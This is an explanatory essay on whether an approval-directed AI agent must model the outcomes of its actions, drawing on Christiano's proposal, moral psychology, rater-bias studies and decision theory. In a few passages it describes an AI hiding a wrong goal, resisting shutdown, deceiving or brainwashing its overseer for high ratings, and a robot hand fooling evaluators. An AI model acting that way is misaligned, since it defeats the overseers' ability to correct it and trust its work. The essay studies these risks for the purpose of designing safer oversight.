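# Why predicting an overseer's approval may require modeling action outcomes

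## What is an approval-directed agent, and what is the objection to it?

An approval-directed agent is a proposed AI system that predicts how highly a particular person would rate each action open to it, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea in a December 2014 blog post, *Approval directed agents*, as an alternative to the goal-directed agent. A goal-directed agent takes whatever action it forecasts will best bring about the outcomes it prefers, whether a programmer wrote in that preference or training produced it. Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI had assumed goal-directed machines and focused on how to give them good goals, but Christiano asked whether a machine could do the same useful work without such goals.

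The main objection is that people often rate an action by the results they expect from it. A machine that predicts these ratings accurately would then seem to need some knowledge of what actions lead to. If it acts on its predictions, it would seem to be choosing actions for their results, as a goal-directed agent does. If the objection is sound, Christiano's alternative to goal-directed agents may itself be goal-directed.

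### The rule

Christiano calls the person Hugh and the machine Arthur. Hugh is the overseer, the person (or person aided by machines) whose judgement of an action the system tries to match. For every action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Approval is the rating the overseer gives an action, or would give after long thought, and the approval predictor is the part of the system that estimates it.

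Hugh rarely rates actions himself. Arthur usually predicts the rating Hugh would give, and the prediction can assume that Hugh has assistants, powerful computers and hours to consider a decision Arthur must make in a fraction of a second. In the easiest implementation Christiano describes, the programmers already have a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any sentence of ordinary language. For each action, the program uses this system to estimate the number Hugh would give, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good the action is. It then performs the action with the highest expected rating. In a harder case, no such system exists, and the predictor has to learn what approval is from examples of Hugh's ratings.

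Some notation makes the contrast with a goal-directed agent exact. Write o for a possible outcome, P(o | a) for the probability that the machine assigns to o if it takes action a, and U(o) for how good o is by the machine's own preferences. A goal-directed agent takes the action a that maximises

Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An approval-directed agent takes the action a with the highest expected value of V(a), where V(a) is how good the overseer would consider a to be on reflection. The letters U and V come from *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up that Christiano wrote about a year after the first post. Unlike the goal-directed rule, the approval-directed rule doesn't mention outcomes or their probabilities. The objection is that they are still implicit in V.

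The two rules can lead to different actions. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move that gives it the best chance of winning, while an approval-directed agent plays the move that Hugh would think best. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, and Christiano accepts that this makes Arthur's decisions only as good as the weaker of the two allows. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving the imagined Hugh more time and better help, and by having each system help oversee a more capable successor.

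### Why Christiano proposed it

One motive was that judging an action seems much easier than judging a whole future. Anyone who wants to give a powerful machine the right goal has to say which futures are good, and a future may last billions of years and contain societies very unlike ours. Christiano argues in the follow-up that nobody could evaluate a whole future well without learning more than humanity yet knows and becoming a very different and wiser person. To judge an AI system's action well enough to guide it, he thinks, the overseer needs to know only what the system knows. For example, if the system is choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the overseer needs to know only what the system knows about where the diamond is. People could actually do this much reflection, so developers could record their judgements and train a system on them.

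This argument limits how much the overseer has to know, but the overseer still has to consider consequences. Nothing in it suggests that Christiano thought the overseer should ignore them.

The other motive was that mistakes ought to do less damage. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide this. If Hugh is apathetic and evaluates an approval-directed agent's proposed actions only superficially, Christiano expects the agent to be lackadaisical. He also expects someone to notice and fix the problem, unless Hugh went out of his way to approve of actions that concealed it. He adds that a goal-directed system may achieve its goal better by continuing to run, whereas an approval-directed system shuts down if its user would rate shutting down highly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the claim as being that approval-directed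 agents offer many of the benefits of goal-directed systems without some of their worst pitfalls.

One of Christiano's examples motivating approval-direction also illustrates the objection to it. He imagines an agent considering whether to take its user's brain apart to learn more about what the user wants, and remarks that it takes no genius to see that the user won't approve. He is surely right, but the disapproval is easy to predict largely because everyone knows that taking a person's brain apart kills them.

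### The objection in five steps

Written out, the argument goes as follows.

1. The overseer rates actions by the results he expects from them.
2. An accurate approval predictor must reproduce those ratings.
3. So the predictor must carry information about the results of actions.
4. The system acts on the predicted ratings, taking whichever action comes out highest.
5. So the system chooses actions by their forecast results, as a goal-directed agent does.

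The information in step 3 is an outcome model, or world model. It can be explicit or implicit, as long as one could work out the probable results of an action from it. A detailed simulator would count, and so would learned associations if one could in principle derive a forecast from them. Step 5 is about choosing by consequences, which means selecting an action because its forecast results rank highest under some preference.

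Suppose Arthur looks after the computers in Hugh's office and the disk is nearly full. Arthur could delete the old financial records or order more storage. Hugh would rate the deletion close to 0, because he expects a tax inspection in the spring. A predictor that gets this rating right plausibly represents a link between missing records and trouble in the spring. It might instead hold only the rule that Hugh dislikes the deletion of financial records, in which case step 3 looks weaker. Because the predicted rating for deletion is so low, Arthur orders the storage, and an onlooker would naturally say he did this so that Hugh would get through the inspection.

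In the notation above, step 1 amounts to

V(a) = Σ Pₕ(o | a) · Uₕ(o),

where the subscript marks Hugh's own probabilities and Hugh's own preferences. Put that into the approval-directed rule and the result has the same form as the goal-directed rule. Arthur is maximising expected utility after all. But the probabilities and the utilities are both Hugh's, so the substitution does not turn Arthur into a machine that acts on its own forecasts and its own preferences. How much comfort to take from that is a large part of the dispute.

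Christiano's post gives grounds for step 1. Under the heading "How should Hugh rate?" he writes that if Hugh expects action a to have better consequences than action b, he should give a the higher rating. Later, discussing a bridge that may collapse, he advises Hugh to "give ratings that reflect the utilities of possible outcomes", so far as Hugh knows them. The follow-up describes V as a function that "encodes reasoning about the consequences of each possible action".

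In later technical work, approval still depends on an action's expected consequences. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) defines an approval-optimal policy as one that maximises expected approval in every state, and specifies that approval of an action accounts for its long-term consequences. In *MONA* (2025), the overseer rates each action by how useful he expects it to be for the rest of the task. In one version, he predicts how he would finish the task himself and approves the action if it would help him do so.

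The designers have good reason to want Hugh to consider results when he rates actions, since otherwise the top-rated action would be useful only by luck and nobody would have a reason to build Arthur. But these passages are advice to an overseer or definitions of a training signal, so they are poor evidence about how people rate actions when nobody has told them how. Somebody could also build an approval-directed agent around an overseer who rates quite differently. Step 1 is therefore difficult for a defender of the original proposal to reject, but more open to doubt as a general claim about approval.

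Christiano raises a version of the problem himself near the end of the 2014 post. One of his three big concerns is whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He calls this "probably the most important follow-up question" and guesses that the answer will depend on how AI develops. As a remedy, he suggests having approval govern the system's internal decisions as well as its outward ones.

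### Three claims that people run together

People who raise the objection may mean that the predictor contains forecasts, that it plans, or that the whole system pursues outcomes. The five steps support these claims to very different degrees.

The most modest claim is that the predictor contains forecasts, and steps 1 to 3 support only this claim. A system can contain forecasts without acting on them. For example, a life insurer's mortality table contains forecasts of deaths but does nothing to cause them.

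The claim that the predictor plans is about how it arrives at its estimates. Predicting a thoughtful person is difficult, and a capable predictor may have to choose which calculations to run and which facts to look up based on what it expects to improve the prediction. In Christiano's example, Arthur might perform a calculation because it will help predict Hugh's rating, and then an apparently approval-directed machine has internal goals. *Possibility of act-based agents*, a wiki page by IssaRice that collects sceptical remarks about designs of this type, quotes a stronger claim, that a predictor of any system containing goal-pursuing reasoners, such as a human in a room, must itself use some goal-pursuing machinery. None of this follows from the five steps. Step 3 concerns what information the predictor holds, not how it got that information, so the claim about planning needs a separate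 argument.

Step 5 claims that the whole system pursues outcomes, and assessing that claim requires a standard for when a system pursues an outcome. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offers one in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations of the game for the best move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. They play identically. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to any half-competent opponent. Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

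Arthur's result on this test depends on whether Hugh would take the new rule into account when rating moves. If he would, the ratings change and Arthur plays to the new rule, just as a machine trying to win would. If nothing in the imagined rating process would bring the change to Hugh's attention, Arthur keeps making rows of three and losing, even if its own records show that the rule has changed. Arthur chooses the moves Hugh would rate highly, and these are winning moves only as far as Hugh is well informed.

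Whether to call that pursuing a goal is partly a question of words. In the post, Shah says that agents that behave in a goal-directed way because they are looking at some other agent are not goal-directed themselves. A commenter asked why doing what another agent likes doesn't count as a goal. Shah replied that he now broadly agreed and would no longer call such a system "not goal-directed", but that it still matters whether an AI is pursuing goals that belong to someone else. The concession seems right about the word, but it leaves open what such a system would do in practice.

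Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, discusses which plans such a system would reject in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026); IDA is a training scheme of Christiano's that Byrnes does not expect to work. A machine that seeks a high rating from a human has a reason to deceive or brainwash him, since the brainwashed human will rate it highly. An approval-directed agent scores a plan to brainwash him by his present judgement, and he finds the plan appalling, so it scores badly. Byrnes sees two unsolved difficulties. The scoring has to happen far too often for a real person to do it, so the system needs a learned substitute, whose judgements may differ from the person's. The overseer's knowledge also limits which plans he can sensibly judge. Even where the scheme works as intended, it relies on forecasts, because the overseer or his substitute can object to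 the brainwashing plan only if he can tell that it ends in brainwashing.

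## Do overseers approve actions because of the consequences they expect?

Christiano tells Hugh to rate actions by the consequences he expects, so an overseer who follows that advice satisfies step 1 of the objection. An overseer without that advice may rate actions on some other basis. For example, Hugh might rate Arthur's option of deleting the old financial records low because he expects the tax inspector to ask for them. He might instead apply a rule, such as keeping all records for seven years, without thinking about inspectors himself, even though the firm adopted the rule because of what happens to firms that don't keep their records. Or he might simply dislike destroying records.

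All three Hughs rate the deletion close to 0, but if the tax office already held copies of everything, the forecasting Hugh would raise his rating and the other two would not. Step 1 in its strict form, V(a) = Σ Pₕ(o | a) · Uₕ(o), describes only the forecasting Hugh. If it is true of people in general, their ratings should change when the expected results get better or worse, and two acts with equally good expected results should get the same rating.

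### Judging the act and judging the outcome

The trolley problem is a pair of thought experiments from moral philosophy in which the act differs but the results are the same. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it, which would kill that person. A large majority of people approve of flipping the switch, but only a small minority approve of pushing.

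The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) explains such cases by distinguishing two ways people value actions. With outcome-based value, a person uses a causal model of the world to predict an action's outcome, and values the action accordingly. With action-based value, the person has learned from past rewards and punishments that a type of action is good or bad, but keeps no record of what made it so. Cushman takes the distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Researchers in that field call the corresponding algorithms model-based and model-free.

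Action-based value still comes from past results. Hugh's dislike of destroying records, for example, may be left over from some disaster he has forgotten. Unlike a forecast, this dislike stays the same even when a particular deletion would be harmless.

Cushman's main evidence is an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2012. Participants performed pretend harms, such as firing a fake gun at someone or striking a table with a plastic baby doll. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than those of people who watched someone else perform these acts or who made matching movements with no violent meaning. Participants knew that nobody would get hurt. If they had been imagining harm anyway, watching should have upset them as much as acting. Cushman concludes that people are averse to the act itself, though he also remarks that participants would presumably have refused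 to fire a real gun.

The last of five experiments in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) compared moral judgments of killings with the suffering people expected them to cause and with how upsetting people would find it to act them out. Participants read about a terminally ill man who asks an acquaintance to kill him, and considered 23 methods, including pills, suffocation with a pillow and a shot to the head. One group of 50 people rated how wrong it would be to use each method. Another 55 rated how much suffering each would cause. A further 48 imagined acting out each killing in a film, where nobody could be harmed, and rated how much this would upset them.

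The suffering ratings and the film ratings were almost unrelated to each other (a correlation of 0.13), but each predicted wrongness about equally well (0.68 and 0.66). Together they explained 79% of the variation in wrongness across the 23 methods, with nearly equal weights. These are group averages, so one person's ratings would be harder to predict, and the victim died in every case, so the results differed only in suffering. Still, the design is a good test of step 1, and it suggests a formula with an extra term:

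V(a) = Σ Pₕ(o | a) · Uₕ(o) + Aₕ(a),

where Aₕ(a) is how Hugh feels about the act itself.

A defender of step 1 could restore the formula by counting the act as one of its own results, since one result of stabbing a man is that somebody has stabbed him, but this wouldn't help the objection. The objection uses step 1 to show that a predictor needs information about what actions lead to, and a predictor can know that a stabbing involves stabbing without forecasting anything. The size of the other term, expected suffering, does help the objection. By the correlations above, someone who knew only how upsetting each method was to act out could explain about 44% of the variation in wrongness, and adding expected suffering raises this to 79%.

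In their earlier experiments, Miller and colleagues compared people instead of methods, and outcomes seemed to matter less. In one, people's distress at harmless violent acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, had a correlation of 0.49 with how strongly they condemned killing one person to save several. The correlation was only 0.15 for distress at seeing others in pain. But somebody suffers in those dilemmas whichever option the agent takes, so a strong dislike of suffering could push the judgement either way. The mercy-killing experiment avoids this problem.

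### Ratings that follow the result that happened

Outcome bias also leads people to rate a decision more highly because it happened to turn out well, even when the outcome reveals nothing about how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it had failed.

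Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four students said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher.

Baron and Hershey's experiment with money leaves less room for the objection that a death on the operating table hints at a risk the physician overlooked. In it, a man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing.

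Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, and found a larger gap. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Unlike the students in 1988, these participants tended to think the outcome should count. When asked about this after their rating, they averaged more than 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 44 answered below the midpoint. Even those 44 rated successes higher. Neither study included a group that learned no outcome, so they don't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

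This evidence does not fully support either side. Raters clearly care about results, broadly as step 1 claims. But the probabilities and stakes were the same in both versions of each case, so a judge who rated strictly by expected results would have given both the same score. The participants were instead swayed by what actually happened. An overseer who gives foresight approval, before anything has happened, cannot be swayed by the outcome, but a system trained on hindsight ratings would inherit the bias.

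### What raters of AI outputs respond to

Most of the ratings developers collect are of chatbot answers, and developers use these ratings to train the chatbots. The action being rated is a piece of text, and its consequences are whatever the reader goes on to believe or do.

Some rating instructions require the rater to predict an answer's consequences and others don't, and the prompts for AI raters in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) include both kinds. The helpfulness score covers only how well the answer meets the user's explicit request. The rater must ignore safety, politeness and tone, and can give a refusal no more than 2 out of 10. A rater can judge helpfulness mostly by comparing the request with the answer. The harmlessness score covers only risk and potential harm, which a rater can't judge without some idea of what the user might do with the answer.

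Studies of advice tend to mix judgments about consequences with judgments about other qualities. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters scored each reply on clarity, effectiveness, personalisation, tone, flattery and whether they would use the source again. Of these, effectiveness most clearly requires a forecast. When the raters ranked the replies, the researchers also asked them to think ahead about consequences and whether the person would stick to the advice, which suggests the researchers did not count on raters doing this unprompted.

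When nobody prompts them, people reward some features that have little to do with consequences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 chatbot answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023, comparing answers to the same prompt and controlling for the model that wrote them. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points, and the same increase in refusal language lowered it by 2.14. Cautions and caveats made almost no difference (0.05), although the same people had rated the importance of safe answers at 80 out of 100 on average.

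Raters may still consider consequences. Chen and colleagues also found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so raters may use length to guess how useful an answer will be. If so, they do rate by expected results, but their forecasts are crude. Cautionary phrases were a poor measure of safety, since readers did not perceive answers with more of them as safer. All twelve features that the researchers measured, together with the model's identity and the answer's position on the screen, explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings of answers to the same prompt, so judgements about content could account for much of the rest.

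The effect of length also varies between datasets. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and those they rejected 940, and refusals also did little to distinguish the two groups.

Other studies measured more directly whether ratings depend on what an answer would do for the user. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), lay readers' helpfulness ratings correlated only loosely (0.42) with the researchers' own scores for how faithfully the advice served the user's goal. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay raters of emotional support conversations noticed only 60% of the instances of endorsement that two expert annotators had both marked, and chatbot personas that behaved differently got broadly similar helpfulness ratings. Raters who want to judge by consequences can therefore miss the feature that will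 produce them. Harm may also matter little to raters who choose freely. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes from a general chatbot arena, where members of the public choose between two models' answers, did not noticeably favour the less harmful answer.

AI models that rate answers also have shallow preferences. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. All five preferred markdown more often than prose, by margins of 10 to 76 percentage points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Since the content was the same, usefulness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But when Soumik cut answers short, all five models preferred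 the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they weren't judging by appearance alone.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists another bias, similar to the one Baron and Hershey found in people, in which AI judges may overlook a logical error in the reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct.

### Rules, and time to think

If an overseer follows rules, predicting their approval seems not to require modeling outcomes. Suppose Hugh rates every deletion of financial records at 0 because the firm forbids it. Anyone who knows the rule can then predict the rating from a description of the act. The firm may have adopted the rule because of its results, but neither Hugh nor the predictor has to think about them. Christiano makes a similar point about machines in *Approval directed agents*. A programmer may choose a heuristic because she expects it to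 serve a goal, but the program that follows it doesn't reason about the goal.

Hugh can apply a rule without predicting outcomes only if the rule describes acts. "Do not cause harm" describes a result, so Hugh has to estimate whether a proposed action will harm anyone before he can apply it. The same goes for rules against waste or recklessness. In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under him, and one suggested remedy is for Hugh to give risky behaviour bad ratings. Hugh needs an estimate of the risk to follow that policy too.

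Rules that seem to describe only acts often require a forecast too. If Arthur proposes to run a clean-up program, whether this breaks a rule against deleting records depends on what the program will do. Rules aren't necessarily simple to apply, either. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) concluded that most of the problems posed by moral theories, whether rule-based or outcome-based, are intractable, meaning that the computing time grows too fast for any machine to solve large cases exactly.

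How long an overseer deliberates matters as much as the type of rule they use. Christiano's Hugh considers each action at length, which probably makes him rely more on forecasts of its consequences. Action-based value is quick to compute because it needs no model of the world, and Cushman associates it with habitual, automatic behaviour. Working out consequences takes more effort. In studies Cushman reviews, people partly distracted by another task were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save several, and people who accepted the sacrifice took longer to decide. Hugh has hours to think, and assistants and computers to trace an action's effects, so he has little need to fall back on habit. Aiyer and colleagues cite work in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias, which suggests that more careful raters are also less influenced by how an action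 happened to turn out.

None of these experiments gave anyone hours to think, so the extrapolation to Christiano's Hugh is a guess, though a reasonable one. Long thought may also leave some moral objections intact. *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives examples of acts that some people consider wrong whatever the consequences, such as torturing someone to get information that would save lives. If such convictions are shortcuts that usually lead to good results, reflection might weaken them in cases where they don't. If they are carefully considered moral beliefs, Hugh will still hold them after several hours. He may hold them after several years too, but Christiano prefers the shorter period partly because very long reflection could change what Hugh cares about.

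Step 1, the claim that overseers approve actions because of the consequences they expect, is therefore strongest for novel, high-stakes actions that the overseer judges at length. He has no habitual response to an action he has never met, and he has the time and motive to find out what it would do. His feelings about the act may still affect the rating, but nobody could predict the rating accurately while ignoring the results he expects. Step 1 is weak for routine actions judged quickly, because those ratings may reflect a rule, a long answer or tidy formatting, and would often stay the same if the consequences changed.

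Under Christiano's proposal, even routine actions are judged in the more favourable conditions, because Hugh's long deliberation is only imagined. A developer who trains a system on quick ratings from paid workers gets the other kind of approval. The objection has less force against a predictor of those ratings, but the workers are also worse overseers to copy, since they may reward an answer for its length and miss the harm it would do.

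## Whose forecast must the predictor match?

Step 2 of the objection is that an accurate approval predictor must reproduce Hugh's ratings. But Hugh can rate the same action differently depending on how long he thinks and what he finds out. Suppose he first rates deleting the old financial records 0.05, because he expects the tax inspector to ask for them. He then spends an afternoon on the question and has an assistant call the tax office. He learns that the office has copies of everything and raises the rating to 0.8. In the spring, the inspector insists on seeing the originals, and Hugh, looking back, rates the deletion 0.

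A predictor of Hugh's approval could aim at his quick rating, his considered rating or his hindsight rating. The quick and considered ratings both have the form Σ Pₕ(o | a) · Uₕ(o), with the probabilities he holds at a glance or those he would reach after reflection. The hindsight rating is just Uₕ(o) for whatever outcome o occurs. Arthur has to act before anyone knows o, so the best it can do is to predict

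Σ P(o | a) · Uₕ(o),

where P, without the subscript, stands for Arthur's own probabilities. The preferences are still Hugh's, but the forecast is now Arthur's.

"The predictor must forecast the outcome" can therefore refer to quite different tasks. To predict the quick rating, Arthur has to model what Hugh believes, which may be false. The right prediction is 0.05 even if Arthur's records show that the tax office has copies. For the hindsight rating, Arthur has to model the tax office, and needs to model Hugh only to predict how much he would mind each result.

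Human evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball it was supposed to grasp, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this example to argue that developers should model what the evaluator believed. In their formalism, a rating adds up the features the evaluator thinks are present, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes it. The true value applies the same weights to the features that are actually present. If developers know that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the praise to grasping. A model that only predicts ratings would become less accurate if it made this correction.

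Those ratings were a kind of hindsight judgment, since the evaluators gave them after the hand had moved. To predict such ratings, the predictor has to model what happens only to the extent that the overseer sees it.

Developers may also choose a target without noticing. In the version of *Approval directed agents* in which Arthur learns from examples, a clever enough Arthur eventually works out that "approval" refers to whatever rating Hugh later enters. Arthur then learns to predict quick ratings if Hugh enters them within a minute, or hindsight ratings if Hugh enters them at the end of the quarter.

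### The diamond and the chessboard

The choice of target sometimes makes no difference. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gives the example of a diamond in one of two boxes. He argues that if the overseer has at least as much evidence as the system and thinks for at least as long, the system does as well by predicting the overseer's opinion as by predicting where the diamond is.

Suppose Arthur's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A rather than box B, and Hugh rates each box by his own probability that it holds the diamond. If Hugh has the same evidence and weighs it the same way, he rates A 0.7 and B 0.3, and Arthur takes A. If Hugh has looked inside, he will rate A 1 or 0. Arthur can't tell which, but it should expect a 1 with probability 0.7, so its predicted rating is still 0.7. If Hugh has an imperfect detector, he might rate A 0.9 with probability 0.6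 and 0.4 with probability 0.4, which again averages 0.7.

The mathematics behind this is the law of total expectation:

E[ E[X | more evidence] | less evidence ] = E[X | less evidence].

Arthur can't expect Hugh's extra evidence to move the estimate in a particular direction, because Arthur should already have made any change it expected. So once Hugh has at least Arthur's evidence and weighs it well, his quick rating has the same expected value for Arthur as his hindsight rating. Step 3 of the objection is strongest here, because Arthur can't get the 0.7 just from knowing how Hugh's mind works. That number depends on where the diamond is likely to be.

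Now suppose that Arthur has seen the diamond in A, while Hugh has only an old inventory that favours B by 60 to 40. If Hugh never learns what Arthur saw, he rates B higher. Arthur predicts this correctly and takes B, even though its own records show that B is empty. If Hugh had rated the choice in hindsight, Arthur would have taken A.

Chess shows why the condition about thinking time matters, since both players can see the whole board. Say Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that wins by force in fifteen moves. Hugh, a club player, glances at it and rates it 0.1, and rates a quiet alternative 0.6. After several hours with a chess program, he has followed the line to the end and rates the sacrifice 0.95. If he rated it in hindsight, after the game, his rating would depend on who won, and so partly on whether Arthur got the next fourteen moves right.

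In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano suggests that Hugh could rate smaller decisions, such as which lines Arthur should explore, instead of the final move. Hugh may see that a forcing line deserves another look long before he can see that it wins. Christiano thinks that if Hugh could judge billions of such choices at length, the resulting system could be much smarter than Hugh.

It is hard to say exactly when Hugh is well enough informed. One can't ask that his estimate be more accurate on every question, because even a person who learns a true fact will move in the wrong direction on some questions. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano defines "better informed" from the point of view of a third party. Call the two reasoners' estimates E₁ and E₂. The first reasoner is better informed if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of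 estimates,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)],

where the outer E is the third party's expectation. In words, a third party who hears both estimates still expects the truth to be where the better-informed reasoner puts it. Hugh with his inventory fails this test, because anyone who knew where the two estimates came from would side with Arthur.

The test is demanding because a trained system may rely on regularities in its data that nobody has put into words. If there is good reason to think such a regularity holds, Hugh and his assistants must understand what it implies to count as better informed. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that developers who train on real ratings must actually carry out the reflection, perhaps as a week of work with AI assistants, and that nobody knows whether this would inform the overseer well enough.

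According to *Informed oversight*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, a system that maximises its rating also maximises true value, as far as it can tell, if the rating is an "efficient" estimate relative to the system. Roughly, this means that the system can't foresee how the estimate will be wrong. The article adds that even an overseer who is smarter than the system would find it difficult to give such a rating. Hugh could be far better read than Arthur and still not notice that Arthur had copied a report, because only Arthur has a record of which documents it opened.

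Hugh may also doubt his own reading of the evidence. *Evidence*, a philosophy paper, rejects a principle called Reflection, under which a person who learns that her evidence supports 70% confidence in a plane's safety should be exactly 70% confident. The paper considers this too strong because it leaves no real room for uncertainty about what one's evidence supports. By the same reasoning, Arthur shouldn't always adopt Hugh's number unchanged. This weakens the diamond argument only to a limited extent, since Arthur needs only the order of the ratings to be right. If Hugh rates every box 0.1 too low, for example, Arthur still takes the right one.

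### The bridge

Hugh's ratings may rank the actions correctly in every possible case and still lead Arthur to the wrong one. In the bridge example from *Approval directed agents*, Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1% but believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose there is also a slightly slower detour. Hugh could give the best action 1 and every other action 0, which Christiano considers good enough in simple environments. Or he could rate each action by its outcome, with a safe crossing at 1, the detour at 0.995 and a collapse at 0.

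| Hugh's scale | Action | Rating if the bridge holds (99%) | Rating if it collapses (1%) | Arthur's expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action gets 1 | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Utility of the outcome | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Utility of the outcome | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Hugh knows the truth in every case and gives the better action the higher rating on both scales. Yet Arthur crosses under the best-action scale and takes the detour under the utility scale. Ratings on the best-action scale show which action is better but not by how much, so driving into the river scores 0, the same as wasting a few minutes on an unnecessary detour. On that scale, Arthur would cross at any risk below 50%. On the utility scale, it would cross only at a risk below 0.5%, which is right for anyone who values the outcomes that way.

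The 1% is Arthur's forecast. Hugh has no such uncertainty because he knows whether the bridge will stand. His ratings supply only the value of each outcome, and Arthur can weigh the risk properly only if the ratings keep those values in proportion. When they do, Arthur's expected rating is Σ P(o | a) · Uₕ(o), the same as if Hugh waited to see whether the bridge fell before giving his rating.

Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to set aside what he knows and give the highest rating to the action that is best given what Arthur knows. With a 1% risk of collapse, that action is the detour, which gets a 1 even if the bridge would have held. Hugh therefore has to know how likely Arthur thinks a collapse is. Christiano notes that both remedies are easier if Hugh understands Arthur's thinking, and suggests that Hugh should probably use both. The problem arises only because Arthur is unsure what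 Hugh will say, and either scale would work if Arthur knew exactly.

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons, in which a rater chooses the better of two answers, and comparisons lose the same information as the best-action scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters' choices depend on something missing from the training data, the standard method for learning from comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average probability that raters prefer an option to the alternatives. If developers instead collect numerical utilities and fit them by least squares, they get expected utility.

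In the bridge example, the missing fact is whether the bridge will hold. Crossing wins 99% of the comparisons, so a predictor trained on them ranks it first, while one fitted to Hugh's utilities ranks the detour first. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and harms a few a great deal. They propose estimating a distribution of possible scores for each option, so that developers can mark down options whose scores vary widely. That wouldn't help a predictor that had seen only comparisons of the crossing with the detour, because the 99% doesn't reflect how bad a collapse would be.

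### Two decision theories in one agent

Hugh and Arthur might agree on all facts and values and still rank actions differently, because they disagree about what counts as a result of an action. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one that holds $1,000. Before the person chooses, a predictor who is right 90% of the time puts $1 million in the closed box if he predicts that the person will take it alone, and otherwise leaves it empty. The person's choice cannot change what is in the box.

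Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the contents. The million is 90% likely if the chooser takes one box, for an expected $900,000, and 10% likely if the chooser takes both, for an expected $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asked which decision theory an approval-directed agent follows. He found that two theories guide its behaviour, the one the agent uses to maximise its rating and the one the overseer uses to compute the expected utility of the agent's action. What the overseer bases the rating on determines which theory governs the behaviour.

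Suppose Hugh sees only which boxes Arthur takes, and never the money. Arthur's choice then determines Hugh's rating, so Arthur takes whichever option Hugh rates higher, regardless of which decision theory Arthur itself follows. If Hugh follows evidential decision theory, he rates taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000, so Arthur takes one. If Hugh follows causal decision theory, he rates taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking one, so Arthur takes both.

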